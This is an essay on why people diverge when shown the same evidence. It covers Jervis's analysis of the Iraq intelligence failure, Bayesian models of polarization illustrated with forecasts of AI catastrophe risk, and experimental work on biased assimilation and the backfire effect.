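The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They found no active programs. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) used the large amount of material that official inquiries had made public to examine the evidence that had led American and British intelligence agencies to this belief.

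The belief was plausible before any particular report arrived. Saddam had used poison gas against Iran and had pursued other such weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. He had the money, technicians and suppliers to start again, and he had no other obvious reason to obstruct the United Nations inspectors, as he was doing. Jervis considers this plausibility the fundamental cause of the failure, because it affected how analysts read everything else.

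After the 1991 war, the agencies had also discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's programs, partly because Iraq had gone to great lengths to hide them. Analysts were determined not to repeat that mistake, which made them more likely to overestimate the programs.

When searches found little, analysts took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. In one memo, the CIA drew this conclusion about suspected biological weapons units from inspectors' years of fruitless searches. When aerial photographs seemed to contradict an important source, analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception. When Saddam agreed to new inspections in the fall of 2002, they concluded that he did so partly because he was confident the inspectors would find nothing. The Americans also intercepted orders telling military bases to remove traces of banned weapons. They interpreted these as another attempt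 at concealment, although a government trying to show it had given up its weapons might have sent the same orders.

Finding weapons would have confirmed the analysts' belief, but by this point they also took finding none as confirmation. Jervis accepts that concealment was a reasonable hypothesis, given Iraq's record. He criticizes the analysts for treating it as a fact and never asking what Iraq would look like if it had nothing to hide.

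Analysts were much less skeptical of reports that fitted what they already believed. An Iraqi source code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He had made this up, but it fitted their beliefs. Some CIA officers who handled reports from human sources apparently thought the analysts were best placed to judge him, by checking whether his information fitted the other evidence. This was circular, because analysts could trust Curveball for confirming their beliefs and then become more confident in those beliefs because a trusted source had confirmed them. His account may have fitted so well because he had looked the subject up on the internet.

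Curveball's stories even led the analysts who worked on chemical weapons to raise their estimates and state them more firmly. This reasoning had some basis, since a ruler who is secretly making one banned weapon is more likely to be making another. Jervis defends this kind of reasoning in principle, because several weak reports can add up to a strong case if each has some chance of being true. But the analysts overestimated how many independent sources they had, and they don't seem to have noticed how much each conclusion relied on the others.

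Another important piece of evidence was a shipment of aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to import secretly. A CIA analyst who had worked in the uranium enrichment industry quickly decided that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The CIA told policymakers this before other agencies had examined the evidence, and then found it hard to back down. The tubes were for artillery rockets, but the US Army's specialists, who should have known, called them a poor choice for rockets because they had overlooked the Italian model that Iraq had copied. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Jervis isn't sure why. They may have believed reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, because a technical failure kept them from receiving the CIA cable that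 discredited them.

Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995 and told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programs were moribund. The public heard instead that he had said the programs were continuing. Jervis can't explain who spread this false version or why the intelligence agencies paid so little attention to what Kamel had actually said.

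### Could better analysis have got Iraq right?

Jervis thinks better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without changing their basic conclusion. He writes that the evidence was good enough to win a civil suit against Saddam, but that the agencies presented it as if it would hold up in a criminal trial. Nobody at the time, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world, proposed anything close to what we now think Saddam was doing. Jervis also doubts that the true explanation fitted the available evidence better than the false one.

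This seems fair for the fall of 2002, but less so for the following March. By then the inspectors had returned, found nothing at a supposed biological weapons site, and seen Iraqis using the aluminum tubes in rockets. Yet neither the American nor the British agencies reconsidered their estimates. Jervis suspects that the analysts had realized war was coming whatever they said, and had stopped looking hard at the evidence. He returned to the question in *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), a review of Britain's official inquiry into the war. He wrote that the same explanation might hold for the British, but that everyone had learned from Iraq that plausible things aren't always true.

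Others give politics a much larger role. Rovner (2012), a scholar of intelligence, blames a complete collapse in relations between the agencies and policymakers, who pressured the agencies into inflating worst-case scenarios. Jervis had expected to find something similar, but several comparisons changed his mind. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war apparently also thought Iraq had active weapons programs. Much of the American estimate dated from Bill Clinton's presidency, before anyone was pressing for an invasion. And when the Bush administration pushed the agencies to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, they refused.

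These comparisons make it unlikely that pressure created the belief. They are weaker evidence that pressure didn't affect how confidently the agencies stated it. Jervis concedes that the political atmosphere encouraged too much certainty and discouraged anyone from reopening the question. So he and Rovner could each be right about part of the failure.

### Signals, noise and the observer

People often describe intelligence work as picking out signals from noise, an idea that owes much to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor. Signals are the clues to what is really going on, and noise is everything else. This makes it sound as if each piece of information were already one or the other, and a good analyst only had to sort them.

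After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many critics similarly complained that the agencies had failed to "connect the dots". Jervis objects that there are countless dots and many ways to connect them. We now think someone should have investigated the few Arabs who were attending flying schools without obvious job prospects. He says that if the attackers had used trucks full of chemicals, we would think the same about Arabs at truck-driving schools. The reports about the student pilots would have been the same, but nobody would remember them.

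That example concerns hindsight, but beliefs also affect what people notice before an event. In 1962, several ships with unusually large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water, so their cargo was bulky but light, probably missiles. Jervis thinks that only someone trying to prove that the Soviet Union would take enormous risks was likely to notice these details.

Even a deliberate signal can mean something different to the person who receives it than the sender intended. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis describes how President Theodore Roosevelt sought British help during a dispute with Japan in 1907 and 1908. Roosevelt made the situation look tense, expecting Britain to restrain the Japanese. But the British thought the Japanese were being sensible and Roosevelt was playing a dangerous game, so his show of alarm made them less willing to help.

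The ships were riding high because of what they carried, whether or not anyone looked at them. But noticing that fact and deciding what it is evidence for depend on the observer. Jervis never suggests that all readings are equally good. If they were, nobody could be said to have missed a signal, and much of his work is about people who did.

### Do some actions speak for themselves?

Some theorists of international relations think the meaning of certain signals depends much less on the observer. A government can promise peace whether or not it means it, so its rivals should ignore the promise. If it withdraws troops or scraps missiles, they should take that more seriously, because a government planning a war would need those forces. On this account, rivals should judge a state by actions like these or by changes in its military strength. They can start with different opinions, but strong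 evidence against those opinions should at least make them less confident.

Yarhi-Milo tested these ideas against a psychological theory of her own in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She studied how British leaders and intelligence services judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how American leaders and intelligence services judged the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She drew on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She chose cases that should have favored the rival theories. Germany was rearming at an unprecedented rate, so anyone who judged states by their weapons should have reacted to the buildup. Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions that required very large sacrifices, which should have reassured anyone who judged states by their actions.

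The evidence fitted her theory, the *selective attention thesis*, better than either rival theory. Political leaders relied on their own expectations and theories, and on vivid information such as their impressions of foreign leaders they had met, even though friendly talk requires no sacrifice. They sometimes ignored actions that did require sacrifice. Intelligence agencies focused on the other side's weapons, which they had spent years learning to count.

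This supports Jervis on the main point, since someone who already distrusted the other side could see even a concession that required real sacrifice as a trick or a way of saving money. It also shows that two people may disagree because they are looking at different evidence, which can depend on their jobs as well as their beliefs. Jervis's early hypotheses mostly leave out this source of disagreement.

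The test was stronger in some cases than in others. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that under Carter, the American agencies' focus on Soviet weapons fits both her theory and the theory that states judge one another by military strength equally well. Like the German ships off Norway, it doesn't help in choosing between the two explanations. She also doesn't try to establish who judged the adversary correctly, and her theory can't predict when a particular leader will change their mind.

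Jervis's account has a similar weakness. If someone changes their mind, we can say the evidence was unusually clear, and if they don't, we can say they held their theory with great confidence. Unless we measure confidence and clarity beforehand, almost any outcome will fit. Jervis was aware of some of the difficulties. In *Deterrence and Perception*, he argued that a state's reputation for weakness should be slow to change, but admitted that this plausible idea still lacked evidence. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, he warned that studying only failures can't show what causes them, because the same habits may be just as common in successes. He also considered that he might see expectations at work everywhere because his earlier research had taught him to expect them, though he doubted that this was the whole story.

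### Jervis's advice to analysts

In 1968, Jervis suggested several precautions. Analysts should remember that a conclusion may seem obvious only because of what they already believe, and look harder at evidence that others think contradicts it. They should be suspicious when unrelated beliefs all favor the same policy. Before events unfold, they should write down what would count for and against their theory, so they can tell when something should surprise them. Their employers should avoid tying careers, or an agency's identity, to one view of an opponent. After Iraq, Jervis also urged analysts to ask what evidence they should be seeing if they were right, and to take its absence seriously. Governments should have people argue for unpopular views, even though this takes time and causes quarrels. He thought this would work better if those people believed what they were arguing.

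## Can two reasonable people draw opposite conclusions from the same fact?

Jervis thought it was often sensible to fit new evidence to old beliefs, but he couldn't quantify how much of this was sensible. Probability theory provides a standard for judging that when people state their beliefs as numbers.

### Reading the same evidence in the same way

The usual rule for revising a probability, Bayes' rule, is simplest when we write probabilities as odds. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, because the event is a third as likely to happen as not. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. To update, you multiply:

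new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing by 2030 if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe this century, and a 30% chance if it isn't, giving it a likelihood ratio of 3. If the sign appears, someone at the concerned group's starting median of 25% moves from odds of 1:3 to 3:3, or 50%. Someone at the skeptics' 0.1% moves from 1:999 to 3:999, or about 0.3%. The gap between them doubles from about 25 percentage points to about 50, even though both read the sign the same way.

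More signs of the same strength have the following effect, if each is independent of the others.

| | Before | After 1 sign | After 5 signs | After 10 signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 25% | 50% | 98.8% | 99.99% |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.3% | 19.6% | 98.3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 49.7 | 79.2 | 1.7 |
| Ratio of the probabilities | 250 | 167 | 5 | 1.02 |
| Ratio of the odds | 333 | 333 | 333 | 333 |

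The gap between the two people's probabilities, in percentage points, grows for a long time before it shrinks. The ratio of their probabilities moves closer to 1 from the first sign onward. The ratio of their odds never changes, because each sign multiplies both people's odds by 3. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, or *log odds*, a scale on which each sign moves both people the same distance.

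Whether this looks like polarization depends on the scale. Percentage points are reasonable for measuring how far apart two people are on what to do. Log odds are better for finding out whether they read the evidence differently, and here both read it the same way.

Raising the skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 20%, the concerned group's final estimate in 2023, requires a likelihood ratio of about 250, or slightly more than five of these signs. Real warning signs often share a cause, so five alarming headlines may be much weaker evidence than five independent signs.

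The scale also affects how the 2023 results look. In log odds, the concerned median moved only about one and a half times as far as the skeptical median. A likelihood ratio of 0.75 would produce the concerned median's fall of five percentage points, and a ratio of 1.2 would produce the skeptical median's rise of 0.02 of a point. In percentage points, the second change is so small that only the concerned side seems to have moved.

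### How much can people expect to change their minds?

A consistent person's forecast today equals the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. In the example, the concerned forecaster gives the warning sign a 45% chance of appearing (25% × 90% + 75% × 30%). If the sign appears, their forecast rises to 50%, and if it doesn't, their forecast falls to about 4.5%. The average of those two forecasts, weighted 45 to 55, is 25%, their original forecast.

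This limits how likely a skeptic can think it is that they will later become much more concerned. Suppose someone at 0.1% thinks there is a probability *q* that their forecast will later be 1% or more. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average of their possible later forecasts would be at least *q* × 1%. That average has to equal their current 0.1%, so *q* can't be more than 10%. By the same reasoning, they can't give more than a 1-in-200 chance to later forecasting 20% or more.

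Someone can give even the 10% only if they would otherwise become certain that no catastrophe was coming. More realistically, a skeptic who gives an event a 10% chance of happening, and would raise their forecast to 0.9% if it did, must be ready to lower their forecast to about 0.01% if it doesn't.

A skeptic who doubts that anything in the next few years will raise their estimate above 1% is therefore consistent, and isn't necessarily stubborn. A concerned forecaster who expects their estimate to stay about the same can't justify that in the same way. Someone at 25% could consistently assign a probability of up to 76% to later falling to 1% or less, so if they expect to move very little, they must think the coming evidence will be weak.

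The limit applies only to people's expectations about their own forecasts, so each forecaster can consistently expect the other's to move a little closer to theirs. In the warning-sign example, the concerned forecaster expects the skeptic's forecast to rise on average from 0.1% to 0.14%, while the skeptic expects the concerned forecaster's to fall from 25% to about 18%.

### When one report moves two people in opposite directions

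So far the two people have agreed on what the evidence means. Now suppose an AI developer may report that it found a serious fault in a system before releasing it. Is that good news? If developers generally fix the faults they find, the danger comes mostly from faults that nobody finds, and a report is a sign of careful checking. If they don't fix them, a report mostly shows that serious faults are common. Suppose the skeptic and the concerned forecaster agree on these chances of seeing such a report:

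| | If a catastrophe is coming | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix the faults they find | 20% | 60% |
| Developers don't fix them | 90% | 30% |

The skeptic is 90% confident that developers fix what they find. For simplicity, assume neither person's view on this depends on whether a catastrophe is coming. The skeptic gives the report a 27% chance if a catastrophe is coming (90% × 20% + 10% × 90%) and a 57% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.47, so the skeptic's forecast falls from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

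The concerned forecaster gives only a 10% chance that developers fix what they find. This forecaster thinks the report had an 83% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 33% chance if it isn't. Because the report is about 2.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, their forecast rises from 25% to 46%.

The two people agree on every number in the table, and neither makes a mistake. They could still draw opposite conclusions if they disagreed less about repairs. With these numbers, someone who is 60% confident that faults get fixed shouldn't change their view at all, so people at 55% and 65% would change theirs in opposite directions, though only slightly.

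The report also does little to settle whether developers fix faults, which is the question behind the disagreement. After reading it, the skeptic is 95% confident that they do, while the concerned forecaster is only 11% confident. If both learned for certain that developers fix faults, the report would have a likelihood ratio of one-third for both, and both forecasts would fall.

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when reasonable people can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. In their example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player.

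They considered pairs of people who agree on how everything in a situation is connected, including all the conditional probabilities, and differ only in their starting beliefs. If those beliefs affect what evidence a person expects only through the claim in dispute, the two must move in the same direction. The two can move in opposite directions when another belief affects what evidence they expect, as the belief about repairs does here.

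Many psychologists had assumed that two people who moved further apart after seeing the same fact must be irrational, while two who moved closer together might be rational. Jern and colleagues showed that this can't be right in general. In the simplest situation, a single fact can't move two forecasts in opposite directions at all, whether toward each other or apart. Any arrangement of beliefs that allows the lower forecast to rise while the higher one falls also allows the two to diverge.

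In one experiment, supporters and opponents of nuclear power each became surer of their views after reading about a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. One reinterpretation is that supporters may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable and that a safe plant is one that contains them, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant wouldn't have them.

This shows only that the participants could have been reasoning well. We could defend almost anyone's reasoning if we had enough freedom to invent their background beliefs, and Jern and colleagues don't claim to know what the participants assumed. They ran six simulations, each with 20,000 random sets of probabilities, and the beliefs of two ideal reasoners moved apart in 5% to 12% of cases. So the effect doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities, but the simulations don't measure how common it is in real disputes.

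Their own experiment assigned background beliefs to 417 people, so nobody had to guess what they believed. A doctor might think a patient's disease is probably of type Y, mostly because one disease of that type is common. One test then points to that common disease, and another points to a rare disease of type L. Both can't be right, and the second is more likely to be wrong, so the doctor should become surer of type Y. A colleague who sees the same results but thinks the type L disease is common and the type Y one rare should become surer of type L.

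When the researchers asked participants which test was more likely to be right, 43% of those in this situation became more certain of their first diagnosis, compared with 22% of a control group whose test results gave no reason to change. When the researchers didn't ask, participants most often became less certain, so many didn't follow the theory.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), repeated the experiment with 314 Americans. In their version, an ideal reasoner would have gone from 65% to 83%. Again, more people became surer than in the control group (45% against 31%), but the average change in certainty was about the same in both groups, so people polarized less than they should have. This counts against the idea that polarization is always excessive, although the disease was invented and participants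 had little at stake.

### Shouldn't reasonable people end up agreeing?

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Surprisingly, two people can come to agree without sharing their evidence. Suppose Ann sees only that a card is red and gives it a 1-in-26 chance of being the queen of hearts. Ben sees that it is a heart and says 1 in 13. If Ann knows that Ben could have seen only a color or a suit, she can infer from his number that the card is a heart, and she adopts the same figure.

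If the AI forecasters had met Aumann's conditions, they would have agreed after telling each other their numbers, so at least one condition must have failed. People usually suspect the condition that both sides share a prior, meaning that they held the same beliefs before seeing any of the evidence that separates them. But the forecasts of April 2023 were not priors in this sense, because they already reflected years of reading and experience. Two people could share a prior and still start at 0.1% and 25% because they had learned different things. In that case, each forecast should have been informative to the other side, as Ben's was to Ann.

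The proof also needs each person to know that the other has reasoned correctly from their evidence, and this condition probably matters at least as much. Ann can learn from Ben's number because she trusts his arithmetic and knows what he might have seen. A skeptic who thinks the concerned group gives too much weight to long theoretical arguments can hear "25%" and learn little about AI. The forecasts alone can't show which condition failed, and both may have.

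Even a large amount of evidence may not bring the two sides to agreement. In the table of warning signs, ten signs brought both people above 98% because both knew exactly what each sign was worth. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a tiny amount of uncertainty about this can leave two people far apart forever, even if they see the same endless series of signals.

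In the simplest example, there are two possible states of the world, A and B, and every signal is either *a* or *b*. One person is almost sure that signals match the true state 70% of the time, and the other that they match it 75% of the time (the figures are illustrative). Each also allows a very small chance that the signals mean nothing, in which case any frequency is possible. Suppose 70% of the signals are *a*. The first person becomes nearly certain of A. The second had practically ruled out 70%, so they conclude that the signals are meaningless and go back to their prior.

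Before seeing the signals, each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't. If they start at one-third and two-thirds, they end at least a third apart. With starting forecasts of 0.1% and 25%, the minimum gap is only 0.1 percentage points, because a concerned forecaster who became convinced that AI was safe would fall to about 0%, while a skeptic who learned nothing would stay at 0.1%. But if the signals pointed to catastrophe and only the concerned forecaster found them informative, the gap would be almost 100 points.

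A person can reasonably see more and more evidence and conclude that it is worthless. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear program. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof. If they found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

The two people in this model come to agree about how often each signal will appear and disagree only about what produces them. The 2022 tournament showed a somewhat similar pattern, with the two groups fairly close on how fast AI would advance but far apart on whether it would kill everyone.

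Acemoglu and colleagues also found that their result depends on how much probability people give to surprising frequencies. Under some common assumptions, such as normal distributions, people still come to agree. Even when they eventually disagree, their beliefs can stay close for a long time first. Nobody will see an endless series of signals about AI before 2100, so the theorem doesn't predict what these forecasters will do, but it does undermine the assumption that more evidence must eventually produce agreement.

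### Is it fair to look harder at unwelcome evidence?

In all these examples, people take in whatever evidence arrives. In practice, they also decide how hard to think about it, and most look for flaws mainly in evidence they don't like. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly asks whether this is unreasonable. He contrasts it with plain dogmatism, in which someone reasons that because their view is true, any evidence against it must be misleading.

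He rejects dogmatism because it makes a person's conclusion depend on which evidence they happened to see first. Someone who consulted two equally reliable experts would believe the one they saw first, even if they went there first only because the office was nearer. The doctors in the experiment also discount evidence that doesn't fit, but his objection doesn't apply to them, because an ideal doctor would reach the same diagnosis if the two results came in the opposite order.

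Scrutiny differs from dogmatism because it can uncover real flaws. An error in an argument is an error no matter why you were looking for it. Scrutiny can also turn up other explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbor. People who think the death penalty deters murder will probably accept that explanation, while people who doubt it will look for another. If they find a good one, they should give the murder rates less weight, because they now have a reason to expect those rates even if the death penalty doesn't deter murder. Similarly, if someone thought of an innocent explanation that raised the chance of the warning sign from 30% to 60% in a world without a catastrophe, the sign's likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5.

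Like Jervis, Kelly points out that scientists treat unwelcome results this way too, and we don't usually call them irrational.

But order still seems to matter, because people's early beliefs affect which explanations they later look for. Kelly answers that two such people no longer have the same total evidence, since the explanations a person knows about are part of their evidence. Each can therefore be reasonable. But he concedes that people who know they search this way also know which side their arguments are likely to favor, and should be less confident as a result.

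*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) reads Kelly as committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational, which he reaches by contrasting it with dogmatism. But dogmatism is an easy standard to beat. A person could scrutinize the evidence they like as well as the evidence they dislike, and for an important question this would often be worth the time.

Kelly's concession matters more for forecasters, most of whom know about this habit. For a skeptic at 0.1%, being less confident clearly means giving a higher probability. The implication is less clear for someone at 25%, who isn't confident either way. But if years of looking for flaws in reassuring arguments helped bring them to 25%, they should probably lower their estimate.

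Another philosopher, Kevin Dorst, argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that people can often predict which way their own views will go. He thinks most defenses of polarization miss this, the hardest part of the problem. In models like Jern and colleagues', two people may move apart, but neither can expect it in advance, because the evidence could also bring them closer together. If no fault report appears, for example, the concerned forecaster falls to about 8% and the skeptic rises to 0.17%. By contrast, the philosopher G. A. Cohen could have predicted his later opinion when he had to choose between Harvard and Oxford in 1961, because most students at Oxford accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language and most at Harvard rejected it.

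If people were following Bayes' rule in the usual way, they couldn't expect a shift like this, because they should already have made it. Dorst's solution is that some evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning even a rational person can't be sure how to respond to it. His example is a word puzzle with missing letters, where a fair coin decides whether there is a solution. If you find the word, you know the puzzle has a solution, but if you don't, you can't tell whether it has none or you are missing something obvious.

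Suppose people start out 50% confident that a puzzle contains a word, and they find the word in half of the puzzles that have one. When they find it, they become certain. When there is no word, their confidence should drop to one-third. When there is a word that they haven't found, Dorst argues, the letters may look suggestive enough that their confidence should rise to two-thirds, even though they can't be sure that this is the right response. Their average confidence across all these cases is about 58%. So someone can expect to become more confident that there is a word, although each step also tends to make them more accurate.

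Applied to arguments, the idea is that your existing beliefs make you better at spotting flaws on one side. Finding a flaw gives you a clear answer, while failing to find one is ambiguous, and over many arguments your views drift. In an experiment with four coin tosses, Dorst gave some people puzzles that were solvable when the coin landed heads and others puzzles that were solvable when it landed tails. The gap between the two groups' views about the coins was about 7 to 23 points wider than among people who got unambiguous evidence.

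Dorst's argument works better for one step than for a long drift. Suppose you are 50% confident in a claim now and 90% sure that you will end up 90% confident in it. You must then expect that if you do reach 90%, you will be wrong almost half the time, so you shouldn't trust your future self. Dorst accepts this, and allows for long drifts only by weakening the standard. Each update must improve a person's accuracy on the question they care about, but they can forget the details of old evidence along the way. He admits that some readers will reject this weaker standard, and they have a good case. If you can see that a series of sensible steps will probably lead you astray, that seems like a reason to correct for it, much as Kelly recommends.

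### How to tell reasonable divergence from bias

The political scientist John Bullock (2009) concluded that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias, because people who follow Bayes' rule don't have to agree more as they learn. He seems right about any single disagreement, but a person's updates across several pieces of evidence can reveal more about whether that person is biased.

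One check is to ask people beforehand what they would conclude from the opposite evidence. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin is red, black or green. No background beliefs can justify this. The analysts who took both finding and not finding Iraqi weapons as confirmation came close to the same error. In the fault report example, a skeptic who finds a report reassuring must find its absence slightly worrying.

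People should also state their background beliefs before they see the evidence and stick to them afterward. Someone who discounts an alarming report because they trust developers to fix faults should trust developers just as much when reading other reports. It is also a bad sign if someone dismisses a result that doesn't fit their beliefs without allowing some chance that it is correct.

Over many questions, the changes to a forecaster's estimates should average out to about zero. A forecaster whose estimates keep moving in a direction predictable from their existing views is either biased or facing the kind of ambiguity that Dorst describes. Clearer evidence should help separate these explanations, because the drift Dorst defends depends on ambiguity. The forecasts have to come from many separate occasions, though, because a single piece of news can push several people the same way.

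This check is hard to apply to skeptics if we measure changes in percentage points. A drop from 0.1% to 0.05% looks negligible, but in log odds it is as large as a drop from 25% to 14%.

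## Do people in experiments move apart when shown the same evidence?

Reasonable people can move apart after seeing the same fact, but only experiments can show how often this happens. Psychologists have argued about it since 1979, when *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper) described how 48 students responded to reading about the death penalty.

The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared neighboring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results.

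For each study, students first saw only the finding and rated how it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read about the study's methods and its critics' objections, rated its quality and how convincing it was, and rated again how their views had changed.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points more convincing than the other study, while opponents rated the other study 2.2 points more convincing. Psychologists call it *biased assimilation* when people judge evidence that fits their view to be stronger than equally good evidence against it. By the end, supporters also said they had become more favorable to the death penalty, and opponents less. If their views did change as they reported, this was *belief polarization*, since both groups had read the same mixed evidence.

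At first, when the students had seen only the findings, both groups reported moving in the direction of each study, including the one they disliked. The groups moved apart after reading the methods and criticisms, and supporters then said that even the study against deterrence had left them slightly more in favor of the death penalty. This fits the explanation that people accept welcome evidence at face value and look for flaws in the rest, since the details gave the students something to criticize. Edwards and Smith (1996) later tested that explanation.

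### Why reported change is a weak measure

The students reported how much their views had changed, and nobody compared their answers before and after. Someone who has just spent several minutes criticizing a study that contradicts their view may feel surer than before, yet give the same answer to the original question as they did last week.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies using essays on two controversial issues. They found plenty of biased assimilation, and people again reported polarizing over the death penalty, especially if their initial views were extreme. The polarization didn't appear when attitudes were measured directly. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) counted people as polarizing only if they moved from a moderate position to an extreme one, not if they started out neutral and then took a side. They found this polarization "real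 but infrequent". They also had evidence that thinking about the topic might by itself have changed people's views. Ruling that out requires a comparison group, which neither the 1979 experiment nor the 2023 study of AI forecasters had.

The most informative replication is part of a preregistered experiment, one whose plan the researchers published before collecting data. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) used the original materials with new dates, and 118 of their online participants read one study on each side, as the students had. The table compares the two sets of results as Guess and Coppock report them. Positive numbers favor the death penalty or the study that found deterrence.

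| | Supporters, 1979 (24) | Opponents, 1979 (24) | Supporters, replication (50) | Opponents, replication (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in how well done the studies seemed | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Difference in how convincing they seemed | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters crime | 1.4 | −1.8 | 2.8 | −3.5 |

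The 1979 results replicate very well, and the self-reported changes were even larger in the replication, possibly because people answered with online sliders. But Guess and Coppock got a different result when they compared the same people's attitudes before and after, and they know of no replication using that measure that found polarization. The original experiment is good evidence that people rate evidence in a biased way, but not that mixed evidence moves their views further apart.

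People shown two equally strong studies with opposite findings may have had no reason to change their beliefs, since the studies cancel out for a reader who trusts both equally. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin, whose research challenges the older view that people cling to beliefs despite the evidence, told Hobart and William Smith Colleges that she doubted she would change her own beliefs in that situation.

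### The backfire effect

A stronger claim is that people become surer they were right when they see only evidence against their view. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave conservatives a correction saying that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. The conservatives became more convinced that it had. Nyhan and Reifler called this the *backfire effect*, and it became famous.

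Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it is meant to correct. Poynter (2016) covered an early version of the largest test, in which Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter showed 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and it no longer did when they worded it more simply. According to *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024), by the final version they had tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people without reproducing the effect. Nyhan and Reifler also found, twice, that correcting a vaccine myth made wary people less willing to get vaccinated, but another researcher's direct replication failed.

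Corrections usually concern a single fact, which people can accept without changing their minds about a policy. Guess and Coppock therefore showed groups of people different evidence about policies and compared the groups.

Their first experiment took place in June 2016, less than three weeks after a mass shooting in Orlando, with a representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw graphs suggesting that gun control works, some saw graphs suggesting that it doesn't, and some saw neither. Most answers hardly changed. The clearest change was the opposite of a backfire. Among supporters of stricter laws, support fell by seven or eight percentage points when they saw evidence against those laws.

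In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos against raising it preferred a wage about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who saw one video from each side. The two videos also lowered opponents' preferred wage, by about $0.70.

The third experiment included the replication, but most of its 686 participants read other combinations of studies. Reading two studies that found deterrence, rather than two that found the reverse, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

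Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects went in the direction of the evidence, although only 11 were statistically significant. These are averages, so they could hide a minority who moved the other way. Guess and Coppock looked for such people by checking whether opinions became more spread out. Opinions mostly didn't, but answers about the minimum wage varied more among people who watched one of the mixed pairs of videos than among people who watched neutral ones. Backlash could cause that, but so could some people being easier to persuade than others.

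In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) drew on 20 survey experiments. He found that people on both sides move slightly toward the evidence, by similar amounts, and that the change lasts for a while.

The best remaining objection was that nobody had tested the beliefs people care about most. Velez and Liu asked participants to name an issue that mattered deeply to them, then had GPT-3, an early language model, write arguments against their position. Calm arguments did not polarize participants on average, and sometimes made them less certain. Vitriolic attacks made their views more extreme in two experiments. In the 2023 study, moderators had to step in only a few times when exchanges turned combative, so the AI forecasters probably argued in the conditions where polarization is least likely.

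PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which opposing arguments moved political attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Personalized messages and back-and-forth chats with an AI worked no better than one generic message.

### Do some people update less than others?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, both sides are equally rigid, or people at the political extremes are the most rigid. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested all three views in an adversarial collaboration, with a team that included scholars who had published in support of each. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

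Their two preregistered studies covered 6,181 Americans. The second included many extra people from the far left and far right. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. One statement was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants then read that university researchers had found support for the statement, and rated it again.

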